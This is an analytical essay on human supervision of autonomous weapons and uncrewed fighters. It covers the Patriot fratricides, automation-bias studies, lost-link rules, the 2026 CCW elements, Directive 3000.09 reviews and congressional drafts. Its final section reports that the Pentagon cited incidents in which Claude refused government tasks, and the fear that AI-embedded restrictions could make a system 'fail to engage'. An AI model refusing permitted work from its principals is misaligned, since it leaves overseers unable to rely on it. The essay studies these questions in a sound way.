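The uncrewed jet can also gain time by turning away. If it matches its pursuer's speed, the distance stops shrinking and the operator can keep looking. But a fighter's radar usually points forwards, so the jet may lose sight of the contact, and it cannot retreat if it is protecting a tanker behind it. If the jet has nothing to protect and has received no answer, turning away is a good default.

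Given these numbers, an air force that wants one pilot to command four jets has a reason to use group approval or a veto. Singapore made a similar argument about air defence at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. According to a UN transcript, its delegate doubted that a person could intervene meaningfully when threats arrive within seconds, and so opposed a proposal that humans keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation.

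### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system shows how people can supervise a weapon when they have only seconds to decide. Its computer tracks and classifies whatever its radar detects. Depending on the mode, the crew either order each launch or let the system fire unless they stop it.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, queried the jet's transponder, got no reply and fired.

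The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the battery's crew had followed their rules. It blamed many causes. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have covered only those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and spent little time on false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

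A person made the final decision here, but the crew had only the computer's label and a misleading result from a transponder query, so their approval added almost no protection.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre describes the events in *Army of None* (2018). The system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Officers had kept the launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado shootdown, and one officer ordered them readied in case the missile proved real, intending to leave the decision to fire for later. A battery was in automatic mode, so once its launchers were ready, it fired without any further human decision.

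In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating methods were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. The board estimated that the units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With two million such observations, one fatal error per million would produce two shootdowns.

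The board recommended more operator involvement and control. But the automation had worked well against the nine real missiles, and operators who had to take time to study each one might have let some through. A battery could use the automatic mode when intelligence points to a missile attack, and require an operator's approval when many friendly aircraft are in the air. Someone has to be responsible for switching between the two modes, and every officer has to know which one is on.

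John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, thinks adding a person does little good unless that person is an expert. Supervisors spend most of their time watching a system do its job correctly, which teaches them little about how it fails. Hawley wants longer and harder training than the drills Patriot crews usually received.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's habit of relying on a computer's output when they should check for themselves. In an experiment published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simple simulated aircraft and watched its gauges. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students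 followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, although the gauges were accurate and contradicted it.

Experience does not seem to remove the habit. Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues had tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator the year before. A computer message reported an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed, and every pilot who received it shut down the engine. Most of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Investigators who ask an operator why she approved a shot should therefore compare her answer with a recording of her display.

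*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, published by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in 2024, describes a more recent experiment that is closer to targeting, with more than 500 participants in two studies. Participants saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its mark, said which it was, and heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to fire. The robot's opinion was random. When it disagreed with them, people changed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in one study and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

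The participants were not soldiers, saw the pictures too briefly to be sure of them, and had not been told that the advice was worthless. Deferring to target-identification software that is right 99 times in 100 will usually improve decisions. But a supervisor is there to catch the remaining error, and a habit of deferring can lead them to approve it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a similar task in 2024. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing a suggestion. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those who knew more were better at judging when to rely on it. A short introductory course may therefore be the wrong amount of training for an operator.

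The form of supervision matters too. In 2002 Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper had people supervise one, two or four simulated drones. Requiring the person's consent before each automated action had some advantages over both manual control and letting the system act unless the person vetoed it. This was a small simulator study, but it supports requiring approval wherever time allows.

An air force can measure how often its supervisors catch an AI pilot's mistakes. Airports insert false images of guns into the X-ray images that screeners check, partly to keep them alert. Testers could similarly plant wrong proposals among the real ones that an operator reviews, with the missiles disconnected. If operators reject all 30 planted mistakes, the air force can be about 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than one in ten. The test should use the number of jets that the operator will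 command in combat, because someone who catches every mistake from one jet may catch very few from four.

### When the link is lost

All of this supervision requires a working radio link. Under the Air Force's rule, an uncrewed jet that cannot reach a human may not decide on its own to release a weapon. It could go home, stay and hold its fire, or finish an attack that a human has already approved.

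Returning to base is the obvious choice for a jet that loses its link, but it gives an enemy with a jammer an easy way to clear the sky. The return flight can also be dangerous. The Tornado that the Patriot crew shot down was flying back to base, and its transponder was not responding. A jet with no link and a damaged transponder would look much the same to a battery. Planners need to agree on a return route in advance and make sure every friendly battery knows it.

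An uncrewed jet that loses its link can still be useful if it stays and holds its fire. It can jam radars, draw missiles away from crewed aircraft, and store sensor data until the link comes back. The enemy can't be sure it won't shoot. The air force may lose the jet, but nobody is aboard, so staying without firing seems the best default for most missions. The jet should turn for home once it has just enough fuel to get there.

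Whether an aircraft should finish an approved attack after losing its link is harder to decide. Directive 3000.09 requires designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure the system doesn't pick new targets when the link is lost, though it may still engage targets that an operator has already selected. If the link drops three seconds after an operator approves a shot at a bomber, and the jet still has the bomber on radar, there is little reason to stop. If the jet then loses the bomber for 40 seconds, the bomber could be almost 11 kilometres away at 270 metres per second, and other aircraft could have entered the area, so the jet should treat whatever it finds next as a new target.

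A missile already in flight gets its corrections from the jet over a separate link, which may still be working. If the jet stopped sending them, the missile's own radar might switch on in the wrong place and find another aircraft. The safer rule is to keep guiding an approved missile unless the jet has a working abort command and a reason to use it.

Some officers would go further and let a jammed aircraft choose new targets. They can argue that jamming will be heaviest in the most important battles, and that aircraft that stop fighting whenever they are jammed are hardly worth buying. This argument is persuasive when the targets are incoming missiles, which have nobody aboard. It is much weaker when the targets are crewed aircraft, because jamming also cuts off the information that would correct a mistake, such as a warning that an allied squadron has entered the area. Before take-off, an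 air force could allow a jammed aircraft to target missiles but not crewed aircraft, but it would have to test and approve the missile-targeting function as an autonomous weapon.

### Weapons that nobody can recall

Many missiles and loitering munitions have no abort command, so people have to exercise all their control before launch. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by SIPRI and the ICRC, proposes controls on the weapon's parameters (such as its target types), on the environment where it operates, and on how people and the machine interact. When nobody can contact the weapon after launch, the third kind applies mainly to planning and launch, so the first two have to constrain the weapon in flight.

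A rough calculation shows how much effect the limits can have. In this hypothetical case, a loitering munition spends two hours searching a 100-square-kilometre area for mobile radars. In each square kilometre, an average of 0.6 civilian lorries an hour come into its view, and its software mistakes 1 in 200 of them for a radar.

Lorries seen = 100 × 2 × 0.6 = 120

Expected mistakes = 120 ÷ 200 = 0.6

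This count assumes that the munition keeps searching for the full two hours, even though it would destroy itself in its first attack. If the planners find the risk of a mistake too high, they may cut the box to 10 square kilometres and the search to 30 minutes. The munition will then see three lorries on average, and the expected number of mistakes will fall to 0.015, a fortieth as many, without any improvement in the software. It will also find fewer radars, unless the planners know quite well where the radars are.

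A limit on the number of attacks does little to prevent the first mistake, but it caps the damage if the software is badly wrong about something, such as a new type of refrigerated lorry. Even if each munition can attack only once, a force that launches twenty can make the same mistake twenty times. The commander should therefore set the limit for the whole launch and hold back most of the munitions until someone has seen what the first few hit.

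The person who sets the limits also needs recent information about the area. Last month's traffic counts are of little use if a displaced-persons camp opened there yesterday.

### What states agreed in September 2026

The elements that the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) adopted on 4 September 2026 require "control and human judgement" so that the use of autonomous weapons complies with the law. The group's December 2025 draft had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The change in word order was deliberate.

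Israel told the group that the old phrase could lead people to think it meant ongoing human control over the weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, set its operating limits or decide to activate it. Britain supported the change because some useful controls are not human ones. Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session, asked for "human" to modify both nouns. The disagreement matters in practice because a boundary that software stops a drone from crossing is a control, but no person exercises it during the flight.

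Turkey stated for the record on the last day that the text should not "be read as requiring constant direct human control", according to the United Nations transcript. The ICRC reads existing law similarly but draws stricter conclusions. Its delegate told the group that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in each attack. Bangladesh worried that indirect control could become "merely remote or procedural".

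Both views allow a human to set limits and let the weapon go. They differ over how tight the limits have to be. The draft that went into the final week listed four measures, according to Human Rights Watch:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person assesses whether the attack is legal;
- restrictions on scale, target type, time, area and number of attacks;
- assurance that only a human can change the targets and the mission parameters; and
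- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The ICRC considered all four measures a minimum and pointed out that none of them sets a figure, such as a maximum area or time. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. Changes the chair suggested during the week left out the number of attacks, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored. The twenty munitions with the same fault are a good reason to keep it, because limits on area and time would not cap how many of them attack.

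The December draft also allowed states to deactivate a weapon with a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism instead of a command from a person. This makes sense for a missile with no communications link, but a mechanism that destroys the missile after 30 minutes doesn't let anyone stop it sooner.

The adopted text omits several requirements that appeared in the drafts. The December draft would have confined autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". It also called for due regard to ethical considerations when people assess an attack, and Human Rights Watch reports that the final version cuts the reference to ethics. The final version also removes references to design and development, narrows the applicable law to IHL, and drops predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. On 3 September the chair removed an earlier paragraph 34, which dealt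 with manufacturing among other things. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

Losing traceability may do the most damage to human control in practice. Without a record of what the software proposed, what the operator saw and when she answered, nobody can check afterwards whether a person approved a target or only a description of one. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* reports that the chair, presenting the adopted text, explained that it still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. An air force that wants to show it meets this requirement will have to keep records anyway.

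At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text.

### Where the ICRC would draw the line

The ICRC wants two limits that the adopted elements lack, and explains why in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

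The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that attack people, because it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of breaking the law. The law can protect soldiers as well as civilians, and a wounded or surrendering soldier may carry the same rifle and wear the same uniform as one still fighting. The ICRC also expects that police forces would start to use these weapons, although human rights law permits force in policing only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

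The other limit would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and military radars, whose status is very unlikely to change between launch and impact. No force could send an autonomous weapon against a petrol station, even one an army was using.

The proposed ban covers weapons that are triggered by the presence of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. A missile that recognises fighter jets has a target profile that represents an aircraft, so the ban would not stop it from attacking a jet with a pilot inside. The ICRC's own list of objects military by nature includes tanks and warships, which usually have crews. A government that objects to machines killing people at all may find the ban too narrow. Its advantage is that engineers can test whether a weapon complies, since a program that responds to tanks and ignores people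 is much easier to check than one that has to recognise surrender.

This restriction would hinder armies that want drones to find and attack infantry or supply lorries where jamming blocks the link to the operator. They could still use such drones with a human choosing each target, or keep the link by trailing an optical fibre behind the drone, since jamming doesn't affect signals sent through fibre.

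### Russia and the United States

Russia agrees that human control is important for complying with the law, but told the September meeting that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. It sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, and expects autonomous weapons to reduce some kinds of harm. Russia has a fair point, because the right form of control differs between a ship's defences and a drone over a town. But if each state also judges whether its own form is good enough, nobody else can say it has failed. A state could say that a weapon that searches for six hours with no link to its operator is under human control because a person launched it.

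The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, so the Pentagon can require approval for each CCA shot while letting a ship fire automatically at incoming missiles. It could also relax the CCA rule without changing the directive's central requirement.

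The US military's revised targeting doctrine sets out a move from human approval to a human veto, and possibly to full autonomy. The military approved the revision in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg News journalists saw the text, and NDTV carried their report. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions today and "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in the future. It also says that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

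A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement and the doctrine's passage about AI initiating actions can both be true, because the passage is about the future. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law and the rules of engagement.

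The time budget supports the doctrine's argument from speed when a missile is 30 seconds away, because a person who has to approve the response may only delay it. But much targeting allows more time. The pilots who shot down the two Black Hawks in 1994, for example, had plenty of time to ask. A commander who wants to replace approval with a veto should have to show, using the actual mission's distances and speeds, that there is no time to ask.

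## Approving the system before it is armed

US policy treats a jet as an autonomous weapon if its software may choose targets that no human has selected. Senior Pentagon officials must approve most such weapons before development begins and again before any unit receives them. Lawyers must also review them, in the United States and most other countries.

### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The state must do this while it studies, develops, buys or adopts the weapon. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but researchers can name only about twenty with a regular review procedure. The treaty lets states choose how to conduct the review and does not require them to publish the result.

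Reviewers usually first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They then ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its expected use and do not have to consider every possible misuse. For an ordinary bomb, reviewers can rely on the accuracy figures and blast radius, because a pilot will choose the target. If a munition finds its own targets, they also need to know what it attacks by mistake, and how often it does so in each type of environment.

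Suppose a navy wants to buy a loitering munition that homes in on air-defence radars. It attacked nothing else in desert trials, but the navy plans to use it along a coast where fishing boats and a weather station also run radars. Because the legal review covers "some or all circumstances", the reviewer could approve the munition for the desert and forbid its use on the coast until testers have flown it near civilian radars. The seller's legal review is not enough, because the seller may have assessed the munition for a different battlefield. But a small country without a test range may have to rely on the manufacturer's data.

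The United States, Israel, India and Turkey are among the states outside the treaty. The US military has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since 1974, three years before the treaty existed. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system the military intends to buy or modify. The ICRC argues that all states need such reviews, since a state that never checks its weapons cannot be sure it is using only lawful ones. A state outside the treaty can, however, change its review procedure without breaking Article 36. The Pentagon's September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons, for example, gives lawyers ten days to complete a review once they have the required information. Ten days may be ample for a device that fires a net, but for a weapon that picks its own targets it is enough only if the required information includes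 test results from the kind of place where troops will use it.

### The Pentagon's senior review

Directive 3000.09 adds a policy review to the legal one. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

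| Subject | What they verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Equipment, training and doctrine have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Testers have assessed the weapon under those conditions |
| Failures | The design makes them unlikely and limits the harm | The safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
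| Corrections | No separate requirement | Engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

Before development, the officials also check that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everything that is not a target. Formal development begins only after engineers have a preliminary design, so the military can build and fly early prototypes without the officials' approval. Tests and exercises do not count as fielding.

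None of these requirements includes a number. The directive's goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and it expressly does not require the lowest possible risk. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. An assessor should ask which threshold applies to the weapon and how many trials support the claim that the weapon meets it. For example, 200 trials without an error are far too few to show that a weapon meets a threshold of one wrong attack per 1,000 contacts.

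The directive also does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide weapons programs, but no major new limits.

Even officials misunderstand this. In 2021 an Army colonel who worked on counter-drone weapons said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called that claim wrong. In 2026 a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But the directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that attack without further action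 by an operator, so it does not guarantee a person in the loop, though there may be one for every weapon the Pentagon uses today.

### Which weapons can skip the senior review

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review, though not from testing or legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
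- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by selecting only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The first exemption probably covers the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), since the Air Force says a human will decide on every shot. An uncrewed fighter could enter service without any of the three signatures, while a cheap propeller drone that finds and attacks radars would need them all. The exemption makes sense if the operator really chooses the targets, but an operator with a few seconds for each of four jets may only be confirming what the software chose. Pentagon acquisition rules are supposed to require a written finding that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. An assessor should read that finding and check its assumptions about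 how many jets one operator will supervise. Commanders need specific approval to turn an exempt weapon into an autonomous one in the field.

The two exemptions for operator-supervised weapons could let a CCA shoot down missiles aimed at itself or at a crewed fighter beside it without the senior review. Both depend on an operator being able to step in, so a CCA that keeps intercepting missiles after jamming cuts its link arguably needs the review. The exemptions also cover only "materiel" targets, and it is unclear whether these include a fighter with a pilot inside. A cautious air force would get senior approval before allowing the software to fire at the fighter that launched the missile.

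Any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. If an enemy starts launching hundreds of drones a night, waiting months for signatures could lead to more deaths than using an imperfect interceptor. In that case, a waiver should cover only the use of that interceptor against those drones, and it should expire after perhaps six months unless the officials have completed the review.

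### When a software update needs a new approval

A fighter pilot trains for roughly two years before joining a squadron, which then qualifies her for its missions. She has to pass regular check flights, and to retrain if she goes too long without flying or moves to another type of jet. Nobody re-examines her every time she learns something, because one lesson rarely changes how she flies.

An update can have unintended effects in every copy of a program at once. Without updates, a program does not lose skill from lack of practice and will behave the same way after two years in storage, but by then the enemy may be using decoys that did not exist when testers approved it. It makes sense to re-examine a machine pilot after each relevant change, and to give its approval an expiry date in case a change by the enemy goes unnoticed.

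The directive requires a new senior review if a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much from those of the approved version that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Smaller changes still need tests to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. Testers may have to examine a new mode if an update adds one, or test the whole weapon again if the update changes how it moves between modes, for example from searching to attacking.

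"Substantially" is open to interpretation, and small changes add up. Suppose each of 20 updates raises the rate of wrong identifications by 5 per cent. The last version's rate would be about 2.7 times that of the first (1.05^20). Testers should therefore compare every new version with the one officials approved, not just with the previous version.

The table suggests how much to repeat after common changes.

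| Change | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Corrected map or no-strike list | Staff check the data and confirm that the jet has loaded it |
| Repair to the flight software | Testers repeat every flight-safety test the repair could affect |
| Recognition software retrained on the same targets | Testers repeat the whole identification test |
| New type of target, or use over towns instead of the sea | New tests and legal review, plus senior approval if the weapon is autonomous |
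| Operator's approval replaced by a veto | New tests and legal review, plus senior approval unless an exemption applies |

A computer can repeat an identification test overnight, running a new version of the software through 3,000 recorded contacts. But engineers who see the same recordings after every update will start to adjust the software to them, so testers should keep some recordings secret and replace them regularly. Live flights take much longer, so an air force could reserve them for changes that affect flying, sensors or weapons.

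If an air force discovers a dangerous fault during a war, it can withdraw the software's permission to fire within minutes, without new tests, as long as the jets can safely hold fire. It should restore that permission only after the corrected version has passed its tests. Operators may also need to requalify, because the directive requires the services to certify that operators are trained, and an update that changes the display or the division of work can make their old training misleading.

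New Pentagon rules add some checks on the code. Since 8 September 2026, they have required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Development teams must also record which AI models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test software. If a model later turns out to produce a particular error, the Pentagon can use these records to find the weapons that might contain it.

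By contrast, the September memorandum on counter-drone weapons bars a service from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, ExecutiveGov reports. Approvers must also accept existing test results from other parts of the military, and issue interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. These rules are reasonable for a fuze, which works the same way in Poland as in Arizona. But recognition software may perform differently in the two places, so "the same use" ought to include the same kind of terrain, weather and civilian traffic.

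### Who checks the tests

A military service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon has reason to want it to pass its tests, so the Pentagon has a separate office, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that approves test plans for major programs and judges whether the results are good enough. Under Directive 3000.09, this office also sets standards for testing updates and for collecting data after a weapon enters service.

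In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46, saying some of its work was redundant. The Pentagon's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The services will still have their own testers, but the office will have fewer people to question a service's favourable results as software updates increase the number of versions to review.

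The people who want the weapons could also gain more control over testing them. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is meant to create a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate committee's draft would give a similar command its own operational test authority. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. They added that nobody would declare the new systems ready on paper.

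Combat reveals some things that a test range cannot, such as how well a drone works against an enemy's newest jammer, but it is much worse at revealing rare mistakes. Software that wrongly attacks one in 1,000 harmless contacts has about a 5 per cent chance of doing so in an exercise with 50 of them. If it makes such a mistake in combat, the unit may never learn that the lorry it destroyed was harmless. Competitions are a poor substitute for an identification test, but they can help choose between two drones that have both passed one.

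Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly the Pentagon applies its review. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it uses the directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. It could publish the number of weapons approved, rejected, exempted and waived each year without revealing anything useful to an enemy. If officials had approved every weapon they reviewed, for instance, Congress would have good reason to ask whether the review was strict enough.

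### Rewriting the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December, but the Pentagon may have an unreleased one. Anyone preparing a weapon for approval should therefore confirm with the Pentagon's policy office which text applies.

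The memorandum says earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors used it with little regard for human oversight. It argues that AI can protect American troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. It requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. It does not identify which parts of Directive 3000.09 the administration considers unnecessary, so the order could lead to anything from a clearer flowchart to a much weaker review.

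Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the speed in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He pointed out that an ally might respond to such an incident by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy who understood this could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. He wanted answers by 26 June. In the week after he sent the letter, NOTUS reported that he had not yet heard back.

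The concern about bases deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose an American drone based in Germany attacked a German police helicopter. The drone might be one of hundreds and would be easy to replace, but losing access to the airfield could ground them all.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months, which is a good reason for annual reviews. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less worried than Gallego because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. His argument is strongest for faults that hurt the user, such as a missile that misses or a drone that attacks its own side. Commanders have less direct reason to notice software that mistakes a farmer's lorry for a launcher. Horowitz still wanted Congress to write into law the human role in decisions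 to use force.

### What Congress may require

A defence secretary can rewrite a directive at any time, but only Congress can change a law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn the existing review process into law. As Liang describes it, the draft would also require that

- human operators can supervise the system;
- there is a way to intervene in an attack or end it;
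- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control;
- controllers receive adequate data to monitor the system; and
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

These requirements suit an uncrewed fighter, which has a radio link and returns with its records. They are harder to apply to a small munition that flies beyond radio range and destroys itself. A strict reading might rule out a weapon like the Harpy, which finds and attacks radars without human supervision. The committee probably did not intend a ban, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The final text would need to define what counts as supervision when there is no link.

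The draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang regards the list as an attempt to make that phrase specific, while NOTUS objects that the bill does not explain what the judgment would look like. Both have a point, because the list describes equipment and records but not how much time or information the operator must have. A jet could meet most of the list's requirements even if its operator had only two seconds to press the stop button.

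The committee also wants a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most useful proposal, because near misses provide evidence of problems before anyone dies. If an AI pilot recommends firing at an airliner and the operator refuses, nobody is hurt, but without a repository other squadrons might never hear about it. Operators will report such cases more readily if they know an honest report will not end their careers.

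The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter text on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. For example, a weapon that kept no targeting records would be illegal under the Senate draft, while the House text would let the Pentagon consider requiring records and decide against it.

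The two chambers have to agree on one bill. In early October it was still uncertain which of the Senate committee's provisions would survive, including the one for a robotics command. Project Agincourt's leaders did not wait for the result. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), they wrote in a memo of 30 November that they planned to discuss new powers for the command with Congress by the end of December. If no legislation came, they wrote, the defence secretary could delegate the powers he already had.

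### What the Geneva conference decided

International rules could eventually limit what national officials may approve. The states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating such rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. In a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported negotiations, according to the ICRC statement quoted by Anews.

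The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states instead gave themselves two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

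Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate had been watered down. Nakamitsu's view has some basis, because after more than ten years of discussion these states have agreed for the first time to write an instrument. But the rule that let Russia remove one word will still apply when the experts finish in 2028.

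Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could be strict, and it might make autonomous weapons less acceptable even to states that don't join. But Russia, China and the United States stayed out of both earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one. For at least the next two years, an air force that wants to arm an AI pilot will mainly have to satisfy its own government.

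### When the supplier sets limits

Companies can also restrict what their software may do. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went to court over such restrictions. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

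The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and that September it insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, The Vanguard USA reports in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

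In March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had 180 days to remove the company's products, and contractors could no longer use them in Pentagon work. The military has used Claude to analyse data and help identify likely targets, not to fly aircraft, but the same dispute could arise with any company that supplies mission autonomy.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set one aside. The law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that it did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*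 (2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The majority relied partly on incidents in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved them.

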